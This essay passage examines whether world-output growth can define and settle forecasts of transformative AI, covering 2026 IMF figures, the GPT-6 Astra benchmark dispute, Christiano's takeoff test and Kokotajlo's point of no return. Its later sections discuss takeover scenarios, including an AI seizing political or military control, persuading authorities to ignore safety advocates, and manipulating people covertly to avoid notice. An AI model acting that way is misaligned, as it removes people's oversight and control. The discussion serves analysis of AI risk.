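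Trammell suggests that the growth rate might still indicate how fast people feel the world is changing, if the share of money they spend on a good is a fair guide to how much attention they give it. That is close to what many people mean by a transformation, but it is a narrower claim than forecasters usually make.

### World growth in late 2026

AI systems can now do far more than they could when Cotra proposed her threshold in 2020, and companies are investing heavily in the infrastructure to run them. Yet world economic growth has stayed close to its usual rate. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026). Cotra's threshold is six to ten times these rates.

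The war in the Middle East accounts for part of the dip. Global Times' *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz took about 0.3 percentage points off growth in 2026, even after other suppliers and stored oil made up some of the loss. Adding that back gives 3.4%, which is still an ordinary growth rate.

AI already contributes to these figures, but largely through spending to build it. A new data centre counts as output when a company pays for it, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. The IMF credits strong AI investment with offsetting much of the damage from higher energy prices, and it raised its forecasts for countries that supply the hardware, including South Korea and Malaysia. This growth comes before any large effect of AI on how people work, and it could reverse if investors lost confidence.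 The IMF's forecast assumes that the boom in demand for AI will moderate, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

The steady total also hides large movements in opposite directions. Only 32 countries now account for 95% of world growth, compared with 54 in the IMF's April report. Countries that sell AI equipment and import little energy are doing well, while many that import energy and don't take part in the AI trade are falling behind.

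One interpretation is that growth will rise after a delay. British growth reached its nineteenth-century pace decades after the main inventions of the industrial revolution, and firms need time to reorganise around any new technology. The early effects could also be small. In the calculation with one percentage point of tasks a year, automation would at first add only about 2% a year, and ordinary growth already includes some of that, since machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An effect that small would be impossible to see, given that the IMF changed its forecast for 2026 by more than that between July and October.

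The other interpretation is that AI is only weakly linked to growth, so systems could keep improving for years while the tasks they leave to people, or the new goods people turn to, keep growth near 3%. Flat growth fits both interpretations so well that the 2026 figures give little reason to prefer either. They are better evidence against a third view, that AI at roughly its present level would be enough to transform the economy as soon as companies could buy it.

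The delay interpretation is hard to refute unless its supporters say how long they expect the delay to last. Prices and spending offer a better way to distinguish it from the bottleneck interpretation. If bottlenecks are holding growth back, the things AI does well should be getting rapidly cheaper and taking a smaller share of spending, while human work takes a larger share. In the table above, the share for human work rises from 20% to 71%. If AI has not spread very far, spending should have shifted much less.

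## Resolvability: whether a growth milestone can be settled by published figures

A claim about the future is resolvable if people can use a rule and a source fixed in advance to determine whether it came true. "AI will transform the economy by 2040" is not resolvable, because two people who bet on opposite sides could both claim in 2040 to have won. "World output will grow by more than 30% in some year before 2040" is much closer to being resolvable, but the bettors would still have to agree on some details.

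People betting on a growth milestone need to say which quantity they mean. Real output is the obvious choice, but world totals depend on how currencies are converted. The IMF's headline growth rate weights countries by what their money buys at home, while the World Bank's uses market exchange rates. The bettors also need to name a publisher, a deadline and which version of a figure counts, since statisticians keep revising their estimates. The main advantage of growth over capability is that they don't need a judge to decide whether a machine is intelligent.

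The prediction market *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double* is about whether American GDP will double within ten years of AGI. Published figures can quickly settle the GDP milestone, because the rule specifies the official series from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the American statistical agency. The AGI milestone requires a "widely recognized, public declaration", which could come from governments, scientific bodies or a broad consensus of AI researchers, and bettors could argue for years about whether that has happened.

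Published figures cannot settle whether Cotra's definition of TAI has been met, because it depends on a hypothetical growth rate. Davidson's explosive growth can be checked against them because it depends only on actual output.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI made no formal claim in its launch materials that AGI had arrived. Much of the argument concerned the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Humans can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two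 scores for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that each model selects. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% with this second harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result with the standard one. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect on an older model.

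Choosing one harness in advance would have settled Astra's score, but not whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. When ARC Prize released the benchmark, it said a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It later declined to call Astra AGI because closed puzzles with fixed rules don't represent the open-ended world. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gave no definition. Astra meets only one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition.

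Forecasts about benchmark scores can also be resolvable. "An AI will score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness by the end of 2027" specifies a quantity, a source and a date, and bettors could check it sooner than any growth figure. But it uses a set of puzzles as a proxy for AGI, and people disagree about whether that proxy is good enough. Growth is also a proxy for transformation, but it is more practical for a long forecast because it lasts. ARC Prize expects to replace its benchmarks as AI improves, so a test chosen today could be obsolete by 2040, whereas statisticians will probably still be estimating world output.

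Some of Microsoft's contractual rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the two companies needed a way to settle that question. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes a report that, under their agreement, the AI had to be able to generate returns of about $100 billion for early investors. A money figure is easier to check than intelligence, though estimating what a system *could* earn still takes judgment. OpenAI later said that, under a revised partnership, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI.

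### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

The clearest attempt to turn a dispute about AI into a claim about output concerns "takeoff", AI's shift from having little influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. But AI Impacts points out in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) that people rarely specify what would count as a takeoff having happened.

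In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that takeoff would probably be slow. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so slightly worse AI should come first. He expected this AI to already transform the world and make the economy grow almost as fast as the best AI would. His opponents thought that earlier systems might have little effect until some crucial advance. The two sides therefore disagreed about how fast the economy would be growing just before the most powerful AI arrived.

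Under his test, which is defined without reference to AI, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

In these two invented series, output starts and ends at the same level:

| Year | Output, series A | Growth | Output, series B | Growth |
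|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 105 | 5% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 115 | 10% | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 135 | 17% | 110 | 4% |
| 4 | 165 | 22% | 115 | 5% |
| 5 | 215 | 30% | 125 | 9% |
| 6 | 300 | 40% | 150 | 20% |
| 7 | 450 | 50% | 320 | 113% |
| 8 | 950 | 111% | 950 | 197% |

Series A is slow because output rises from 105 in year 1 to 215 in year 5, completing a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins in year 7. Series B is fast. Its first one-year doubling begins in year 6, when output is only 42% higher than four years earlier. Output more than doubles between years 3 and 7, but that interval doesn't count because it ends after the one-year doubling has begun.

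"Slow" here is still extremely fast by ordinary standards, since series A grows more than ninefold in eight years. Christiano's illustrative projection in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, where successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, would also count as slow.

Anyone can apply the test to the past. AI Impacts did so with a historical series based mostly on De Long's estimates. It scaled up the intervals and checked whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. This happened in the thousand years after 4000 BC, when output doubled even though it had never before doubled in as few as four thousand years. It probably also happened between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though records from that time are sparse. On these figures, the industrial revolution counts as a slow takeoff.

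AI progress and economic growth can still differ in how gradual they are. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily but remain too small a part of the economy to matter until shortly before it transformed everything. Christiano replied with a simple model. If AI can fully replace people, total output is human output plus AI output. Let human output be 1, and let AI output triple every year. The total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total therefore almost doubled in those four years, and ordinary growth in human output would be enough to complete the doubling, so takeoff would narrowly count as slow.

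If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.5 and takes the total from 1.5 to 3. Over the previous four years, the total had risen by only about 50%, from barely above 1. This modest difference in the growth rate makes takeoff fast instead of slow, even though AI output grew at a steady rate.

Christiano thought people and AI would complement each other to some extent, which would slow takeoff. He nevertheless raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, with most of that probability close to the boundary. He also thought the result might depend on how one valued AI research compared with other intellectual work. The test specifies "world output" but not whose estimate to use, which matters if the outcome is close.

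Metaculus' *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018) turned the definition into a forecasting question, due to resolve in 2050. In 2025 about 220 forecasters gave a slow takeoff a 57% chance. But on WilliamKiely's related question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (2020), 92 forecasters gave only a 43% chance to any four-year doubling before 2050. A slow takeoff by 2050 requires such a doubling, so it can't be more likely than the doubling itself. Either the two groups disagreed or the people answering the first question ignored futures in which output never doubles that fast. A resolvable claim also needs a rule for what happens if no such doubling occurs.

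### When regulation holds back growth

Regulation could hold down growth even if AI is powerful, so a growth milestone could settle the dispute over takeoff speed wrongly. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes people who refused to count ChatGPT as evidence for a slow takeoff because they expected regulation to limit the economic effect of such AI. Its author suggests a separate term for a future with strong AI but little growth.

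Suppose AI improves gradually for fifteen years, but the law keeps it out of most industries and growth stays at 4%. Governments then lift the restrictions, and output doubles in a year. By this test, this counts as a fast takeoff, even though the technology improved gradually. Kokotajlo describes a similar case in which ordinary delays in adoption cause growth to go from 3% to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between. A sudden advance could also be misclassified as a slow takeoff if someone suddenly builds a human-level AI but high costs and restrictions delay its effect on output.

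Christiano made two claims, that AI would improve gradually and that weaker AI would already change the world a great deal. In the regulation example the first is true and the second is false, so the test correctly counts against his prediction about growth. The result is not evidence about how the technology advanced, so two people who disagree only about that need a different bet.

### What caused the growth?

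A growth figure shows how much output changed, but not why. Recovery from a catastrophe is one possible cause. If a war cut world output from 100 to 45 and rebuilding took it to 92 the following year, output would have more than doubled in a year. Under Christiano's wording, this would be a fast takeoff, even if nobody had used any AI.

A better rule can exclude such cases by measuring growth from output's previous peak. The market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* and Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth both do this, so the recovery to 92 would not qualify. Milder cases have occurred in history, so the rule isn't arbitrary. AI Impacts found that output doubled in the three centuries after 1300, nearly meeting its definition of a fast takeoff, but only after falling over the previous two centuries. It regards this as perhaps a different kind of case from the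 ones it was looking for.

Inflation is easy to exclude, but some questions don't exclude it. *Will AGI cause US nominal GDP to at least double* covers the decade from 2025 to 2035 and resolves on the BEA's figures at current prices, so average growth of 7.2% a year is enough. Real growth of 2% with inflation of 5.1% would reach that rate, and people who bet "yes" would win mostly because prices rose.

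The word "cause" in that title is harder to deal with, because the rule depends only on GDP, not on whether AGI was responsible. Adding "caused by AI" would make the rule match the title, but someone would then have to estimate how much the economy would have grown without AI. If an AI helped to design a cheap fusion reactor, for example, economists might disagree about how to divide the credit between AI, physics and the companies that built the reactors. The bettors would again need a judge, this time to settle a question of economics rather than what counts as intelligence.

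If the threshold is high and the deadline is near, bettors can leave AI out of the rule and accept a small risk that something else causes the growth. Kokotajlo considers space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, and thinks none of them is likely to make growth much faster within about twenty years. He expects robots to speed up growth only because of advances in AI. If world growth reached 30% by 2040 without a collapse beforehand, few people would doubt that AI was the main cause. If it reached only 5%, they might doubt it, since the world economy grew that fast in the 1960s without AI.

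### Late, revised and missing figures

Official statistics are published with a delay and usually revised. A revision of a few tenths of a percentage point would not change whether growth reached a 30% threshold unless growth was very close to it. In a rapidly changing economy, however, the choice of price weights could change measured growth much more than ordinary revisions do.

Revisions can also continue long after the event. Someone who had bet that British growth from 1801 to 1831 exceeded 2% a year would have won on Feinstein's 1981 estimate and lost on Crafts and Harley's 1992 estimate. A rule can keep revisions from changing the result by specifying which version counts, such as the figure in the IMF's database two years after the year in question, though that figure may later prove wrong.

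Either version of De Long's series could settle a bet on growth, but only if the bettors chose it beforehand. De Long preferred the version adjusted for new kinds of goods. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano used the unadjusted version, partly because he trusted it more for comparisons with the distant past.

No rule can make a statistical office publish after a catastrophe. Some people expect growth to remain ordinary until AI escapes control, after which there may be nobody left to measure output or pay a winning bet. Even a well-designed betting market could therefore underestimate the chance of a fast takeoff. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a slow takeoff, a 30% chance of a fast one that society survives, and a 20% chance of a fast one that destroys the institutions needed to settle the bet. Bettors who care only about what they can collect will ignore the last 20%, so they should bet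 as if the chance of a slow takeoff were 50/80, or about 63%, instead of 50%.

### Settling a claim and acting on it

Decisions often have to be made before the final figures that would settle a bet are available, and growth statistics give the least warning when growth accelerates fastest. If each year's figure comes out the following spring, people in series B learn of year 6's 20% growth in year 7, when the first one-year doubling is already under way. They learn that output has more than doubled only in year 8, when it is on its way to tripling from that higher level. In series A, the 17% figure for year 3 comes out in year 4, about three years before the first one-year doubling begins.

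Even when a figure arrives on time, people may not know what it means. In the discussion *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, one participant imagines American output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. He suggests an observer would begin to say the economy might be entering a faster growth mode only at the end of the seven-year doubling. A single year of 9% growth, as in year 5 of series B, could easily look like a boom.

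Forecasters also expect growth to follow the technology. Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* asks when world output will first be 25% above every earlier year. The median answer of 63 forecasters was about four years after AGI, and answers ranged from two years before it to fifteen years after. If they are right, people will probably make many decisions about how to develop and control AGI before growth figures confirm that it has transformed the economy.

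A growth threshold could still guide decisions about how to use the extra output. A government could pass a law now that raises pensions or pays a dividend once output passes a certain level, and a one-year delay in the figures would do little harm.

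## What a single total leaves out: distribution, power, welfare and survival

Fast growth may not reach everyone, which is why a law might pay everyone a dividend once output passes some level. World output adds the value of a year's vaccines, yachts and missiles into one total, and very different mixes of goods can add up to the same total. Nobody can tell from it who received the goods, what they were for, or whether anyone's life improved.

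Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that GDP is broadly a measure of economic welfare, but that it was "totally fair" to object that it misses things people care about. The omission matters more for transformative AI than for ordinary forecasts. At 3% growth, output rises by about a third in a decade, so growth in its parts can't differ very much from growth in the total. At 30%, output grows to nearly fourteen times its starting level, which leaves room for some people to gain enormously while others gain nothing.

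### Five invented worlds

The table compares five futures for a hypothetical world of 100 people with an output of 100. Output grows by 30% a year for ten years in the first four and by 3% a year in the fifth. The last two columns give multiples of the starting level.

| World | Output after ten years | Output per person | Consumption of a typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People share the gains widely | 1,379 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
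| One owner keeps the gains | 1,379 | 13.8 | 1 |
| Most output goes on weapons | 1,379 | 13.8 | 1 |
| AI systems make and use most output, and the population halves | 1,379 | 27.6 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary growth, but whoever runs the AI takes political control | 134 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Most people probably imagine the world with shared gains when they hear "30% growth". In that world, everyone can buy fourteen times as much as before. Their lives may not improve in proportion, because a tenth coat is worth less to its owner than the first, and some of what people want, such as friendship, isn't for sale.

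When one person owns the AI and keeps all the growth, the average is the same, but the other 99 people consume what they always did. The total doesn't show who gets the output, but it is a useful measure of how much there is to share. If total consumption is still the same fraction of output, a 10% levy on the owner's consumption would more than double everyone else's. But a large total doesn't show whether the 99 could make the owner pay.

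National accounts include a missile at the price the government pays for it. If two rival blocs each build 600 units' worth of drones and missiles, output rises by 1,200, even though both may be no safer than before. GDP also doesn't subtract the value of what is destroyed. Bombing a city lowers output only through the production lost afterwards, and rebuilding the city raises it.

The fourth world has data centres, power stations and robot factories that serve mainly to build more of themselves. Half the people are gone and the rest consume half as much. Output per person, the usual adjustment to get closer to welfare, is even more misleading here than total output. It is twice as high as in the world with shared gains because there are half as many people. Whether anything good is happening depends on whose lives count. Someone might approve of this world if they thought the AI systems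 had experiences that mattered, but the growth rate would be the same if the systems had none.

Statisticians might not record 30% growth in that world at all. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) point out in *Measuring the AI Economy* that national accounts come from an economy that organised all production around humans. Most of what AI produces today counts as an intermediate good, like the baker's flour, and drops out of the final total. A new data centre would count as investment, but the electricity one AI system used while working for another would not count separately. Korinek and McKelvey propose a second account that treats AI as an economy of its own, which buys electricity and computing from the human economy and sells its results back.

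They estimate that this "AI GDP" grew by more than 2,500% in the United States in 2025, while ordinary American growth stayed moderate. Spending on AI computing rose by only 142%, and most of the rest comes from a quality adjustment based partly on benchmark scores. They call the link between those scores and economic value uncertain. Separating the two accounts is more useful here than the growth figure, because it would make it much easier to notice a human economy shrinking beside a booming AI economy.

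A supporter of the growth measure can accept all of this. Karnofsky's comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions concerned the size of the change, and all four fast-growing worlds have changed enormously. It is correct to call all four transformative, as long as nobody takes the word to mean that people are better off.

The world with 3% growth is harder to accommodate. Wages, shops and pensions look normal, and a typical person is better off than in three of the four fast-growing worlds. But the company or ministry that runs the AI now drafts the laws, picks the judges and decides which candidates voters hear about, and nobody can remove it. Such a world might have very few decision-makers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its best one to three AI systems. About ten minds would then decide almost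 everything, based on values that nobody yet knows how to specify.

Forecasters could tell the first four worlds apart using other published figures. Median income would show whether the gains were shared or hoarded, military budgets would show the weapons, and a census would show the missing people. Such figures would help much less with the fifth world, because statistical offices have no comparable measure of who holds power.

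### Six measures of the industrial revolution

These worlds are contrived, and one could reply that in practice output moves together with most other things people value. The best evidence for this is Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, which contains the work behind the six charts he later used to explain what "transformative" meant. He listed what he considered the main aspects of human well-being, looked for estimates of each going back to 1000 BCE, and plotted those he found.

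Life expectancy at birth probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until the industrial revolution. By 2000 the world average was about 36 years above its pre-industrial peak. Income per person, in 1990 dollars, stayed between about $90 and $200 until 1800 and reached $6,539 in 2000. Muehlhauser took these income figures from the version of De Long's series that adjusts for new kinds of goods, which makes early incomes look lower. Nearly everyone lived in extreme poverty for nearly all of history, and then the share of people who did began to fall. Energy use per person, counting food, fuel and raw materials, rose slowly until just after 1800 and then rose sharply.

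The other two measures concern power. Muehlhauser wanted a measure of technology that kept roughly the same meaning for three thousand years, and chose the historian Ian Morris's scores for war-making capacity. A society that can drop bombs on the far side of the world within hours can also send medicine there, so the scores reflect more than military technology. On Morris's scale, everything before the industrial revolution, including chariots and cavalry, is too small to see beside what came after. For political freedom, Muehlhauser used the share of people living in democracies, which was 0.69% in 1800 and then climbed steeply.

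All six curves bend sharply in the nineteenth century. Muehlhauser remarks that the different aspects of well-being could easily have risen and fallen separately. If they moved together then, a forecaster might reasonably hope to follow the next transformation by tracking output alone.

The six matching curves are weaker evidence than they appear. They are not independent, because extreme poverty and average income both measure income, and energy use is closely tied to output. The flat stretches before 1800 are also partly assumptions. Muehlhauser drew a slowly rising line for early life expectancy because historians think it changed little, and he set democracy to zero before 1800 because his dataset starts there. His energy and military figures cover only the leading regions of East and West.

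He also found no usable long-run data on happiness, or on trust, community and relationships. He thought the share of people not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but gave up trying to estimate it. These are the aspects of life that might have moved differently from output. The measures also cover only people, and total output counts farm animals only as products. Karnofsky, in *Has life gotten better?*, agrees that life improved for humans in the industrial era, but excludes animals from that conclusion.

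Even where the other measures agree with output, they agree with its level over two centuries, not with the date at which growth crossed a threshold. Most of them turned upwards between 1800 and 1880, but world growth did not reach ten times its early eighteenth-century rate until about 1950. By then, life expectancy had already risen a long way in the countries that industrialised first. A tenfold growth threshold would therefore have dated the change decades late.

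The same charts contain no example of a transformation for the worse. By Muehlhauser's estimate, the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's people without a lasting effect on any of the curves. The First World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918 together killed 4.1%. He would start to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if an event killed 15% or more, but this is a guess, since nothing so deadly has happened in recorded history. He adds that a worldwide authoritarian government could bend the curves downwards without killing anything like a billion people. A rule that requires output to grow ten times as fast would miss both, because the catastrophe would reduce output and the government might leave it growing at 3%.

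### Farming and the quality of life

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which probably had opposite effects on welfare. Karnofsky, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, guesses that farming made life noticeably worse for the average person, even as it allowed many more people to exist.

Karnofsky thinks that before farming, between half and all people lived in small nomadic groups without much formal hierarchy, and he takes 75% as a working figure. Farming let people settle, and settled societies had rulers, often had slaves, and seem to have had about twice the rate of violent death. The world population grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7000 BCE. If all the growth was among farmers, as Karnofsky assumes for simplicity, the nomads' share fell from 75% to 30%.

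He finds little that farmers gained in return. Infant and child mortality stayed about the same. Men before farming were roughly 1.60 to 1.68 metres tall, and later European men were about 1.64 to 1.69, so there is no clear sign that people ate better. But world output would have risen two and a half times over those three thousand years even if average income had not changed, because the population grew.

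Average income avoids part of this problem, since it hardly moved either. But it rose somewhat between the start of farming and about 1 CE, as people acquired larger buildings and better tools and ornaments, and Karnofsky can't find a matching improvement in health or freedom. He thinks it quite plausible that people in this period were getting "richer and more powerful, but not better-off". Someone who cares about total well-being may also disagree with his focus on the average, since they could prefer ten million slightly worse lives to four million slightly better ones, and measuring output can't settle which is preferable.

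Karnofsky holds this view loosely. Today's hunter-gatherers live about 35 years on average, roughly as long as eighteenth-century Swedes did, but some archaeological studies put prehistoric life expectancy nearer 20. If the lower figure is right, health may have improved slowly throughout history. If settled societies were already common before farming, farming changed less than he supposes. In his table of trends from 10,000 BCE to 1800, half of the sixteen rows are marked "unknown", including mental health, friendship and people's own assessment of their lives. The farming case therefore shows that the close match between output and welfare in the nineteenth century may have been peculiar to that period, but it is too uncertain to prove that the two went in opposite directions.

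### Whether growth would carry people along again

It may have been peculiar partly because industrial growth depended on people. Factories needed workers, and did better when those workers were healthy and could read. Governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. Workers who were hard to replace could strike for higher pay or demand the vote. None of this guaranteed the gains, but it gave owners and rulers a reason to care how everyone else was doing, and it gave everyone else bargaining power.

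AI could remove that reason. Korinek and McKelvey observe that AI, unlike semiconductors or the internet, need not remain limited by the supply of human labour. They are writing about errors in measurement, but their observation also matters for bargaining. If output can grow without workers, an owner loses little when workers are ill, uneducated or on strike.

Demand for people's labour has never been enough to make them well off. Farming states needed a great deal of labour and often got it by force. People can also live well when their labour isn't needed. Pensioners in rich countries live partly on output they no longer help to produce, because they can vote and the law protects their claims. If those institutions survived, a small tax on a fast-growing economy could support everyone. The outcome would then depend on political power, which the figures in the fifth invented world left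 out.

If human tasks remain a bottleneck, the people who do them should earn a rising share of spending, so growth would still reach them through their wages. But a bottleneck also makes it unlikely that output could keep growing by 30% a year. Growth that fast is easiest to sustain if AI can replace nearly all human labour, which is also when the link between output and ordinary people's welfare is least secure. The experience of the industrial revolution is therefore least reliable as a guide to economies that would pass the 30% test.

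### The point of no return

People trying to influence the future of AI also need to know how long they have. In October 2020, Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to forecast is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point might come years before an AI has any visible power.

Kokotajlo gave three examples. A developer might have a superhuman AI safely confined but no idea how to make it trustworthy, while rivals were about to release their own. Weaker systems might be earning so much money that nobody could win political support for slowing down. Or AI persuasion tools might have made public debate so tribal that people no longer listened to warnings. World output could be growing slowly in all three cases. He conceded that influence might decline over several years instead of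 ending on one day, and that the loss might already have begun.

Kokotajlo's essay against GDP followed that December. It was partly a response to an argument he kept hearing, that a 50% chance of TAI by 2032 implied nearly a 50% chance of 8% world growth by 2025, since progress is usually continuous and growth would have to be rising by then. World output grew by 3.5% in 2025, so anyone who still accepted this argument would have to rule out TAI by 2032 almost entirely. Kokotajlo thinks the inference is backwards because growth is an effect of AI's abilities. He compares forecasting AI from output to forecasting fossil-fuel use from the trend in global temperature.

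The point of no return may depend on different abilities than faster growth does, and may come after a different delay, so the two need not coincide. Kokotajlo lists ways the point of no return could come first. In several, an AI takes political or military control, or persuades the authorities to ignore the people who want safeguards. Many people reject the argument's premise that this could happen before growth rises.

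Other items on his list don't require AI to seize power, although in most of them people still lose control, to other people or to an accident. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market. A company or government that dismissed the risks might use its AI tools to win the argument about those risks. Causing a catastrophe could be easier than speeding up the world economy, since he thinks dozens of groups could already do the first and none could do the second. Research tools might improve so fast that dangerous successors exist before factories have made much use of the earlier versions.

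Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and he thinks it was already too late for anyone else to change the overall direction. In his reading, world growth did not pick up noticeably until around 1850. He rightly warned against relying heavily on the analogy. A critic later pointed out that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had grown by about 0.4% a year since 1500, nearly three times the rate of the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the leading countries' output was a better measure than the world's, and that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. It still shows that Europeans gained power well before growth approached a modern rate.

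He then asked what people want to know when they argue about the speed of takeoff, and named five things:

- whether smaller failures will give warning before a catastrophic one
- how different the leading AI systems are from each other
- how many people are worried about the risks
- whether many projects or only a few are at the frontier
- how strange and fast-changing the world has become

These could all point to a gradual takeoff even if Christiano's test, which is based on doublings of output, indicated the opposite. Kokotajlo admitted that his own version has no precise rule for deciding whether a takeoff is gradual, but he thought defining the right thing mattered more than precision.

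In one version of the essay, he considered the objection that every measure is imperfect and output is at least concrete. He again answered that relevance matters more than precision. His measure, the point of no return, is better for deciding when to act, but output is better for finding out who was right. Bettors can settle a claim about output, whereas no one could establish the date of a point of no return even afterwards, because it depends on what people could still have changed. He agreed that the market value of leading AI companies would be a significantly better signal than world output.

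Another objection to Kokotajlo's scenarios is that, although there may be several ways for AI to cause a loss of control, there are many more ways for it to be useful, so some of the useful ones should come first and raise growth. Kokotajlo answers that growth accelerates only when AI automates an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that those tasks might well include enough to cause a point of no return. A simple model of bottlenecks partly supports him. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and workers can move freely between them, automating 30% of tasks doubles output. That adds about 7% a year to growth if it takes ten years, but only about 2% a year if it takes thirty. AI could therefore take over a large part of human work without an obvious jump in growth, though not if it did so within a few years.

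### The replies

Most of those who commented on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* agreed with it, and Matthew Barnett added evidence that technological revolutions generally come before the productivity growth they cause. He quoted the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who write that steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required costly restructuring, so such a technology may at first reduce output and employment. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point. A few years of disappointing growth could therefore be a symptom of a transformation under way, which makes low growth nearly useless as evidence for or against such a transformation. The claim that control slips away during those years needs a separate argument.

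The commenter Vaniver objected to the claim that nobody can yet accelerate world growth, arguing that nuclear powers are also trying to make the world richer. Kokotajlo replied that by acceleration he meant growth noticeably above its present rate, say 9% a year or more. On that definition, his claim is that the point of no return could come before even the early part of the climb to the 20 to 30% growth used in definitions of TAI. Another commenter, Ofer, suggested adding foreseeability to the list of things that matter about takeoff, meaning whether influential people expect a powerful new ability in the year before someone builds it.

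One participant in the longer discussion on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* suggested that an AI that wanted to avoid attention might manipulate people without paying them, so its projects would barely show up in GDP. Another gave about an 80% chance that language models would not push annual GDP growth above 20% within ten years, and also about an 80% chance that AI persuasion would become a serious public concern or sway major political events in that time. Someone with those beliefs who planned around growth would be late in preparing for AI persuasion, even though they considered it the more likely of the two.

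Kokotajlo reviewed his essay about a year later and stood by it. He had originally said that the point of no return could well come first. He now said that it probably would, and that most of the risk from AI lay in such cases. He reported that Christiano was not convinced and still expected growth to rise first, because AI products take far less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could put each generation to work, speeding up the economy, in the months or years before a much better one arrived.

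Their disagreement depends largely on how long firms take to put an AI system to wide use and how long developers take to build a much stronger one. If wide use takes two years and stronger systems come every five, each generation will affect growth before the next appears. If wide use takes two years but stronger systems come every six months, developers will have built four more generations by the time the first affects output. World growth near 3% in 2026, after years of rapid progress in AI, fits the second pattern better than the first. This doesn't show that Kokotajlo's further claim about control is right, because we would equally expect slow growth if AI had so far changed neither the economy nor who controls it.

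## Other yardsticks: productivity, automated tasks, interest rates and AI research

If developers can build several generations of AI before the first one affects output, anyone who wants a warning has to watch other measures. Researchers have used four, either alongside world output or instead of it.

| Measure | What it tracks | Neutral about the kind of AI? | When it would move | Could published figures settle it? |
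|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | All final goods and services | Yes, if the effects pass through markets | Late | Yes, with a rule and source fixed in advance |
| Productivity growth | Output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain | Mostly, but it misses growth from simply building more AI workers | Late | Partly, since the estimates depend on how statisticians count capital |
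| Share of cognitive tasks AI could readily automate | What AI could do in place of people | Partly: any number of systems, but only if they replace human thinking | Before output | No official figure exists |
| Long-term real interest rates | What investors expect | Yes, and they also respond to the risk of extinction | Possibly decades before output | The rate, but not the reason for it |
| Automation of AI research | How much of its own development AI does | No | Earliest of the measures of technology | Only with data from AI companies |

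### Productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth left over after subtracting what extra labour and capital contributed. RAND, an American research organisation, calls it the "residual" and describes it as the usual proxy for technological progress. The calculation is

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

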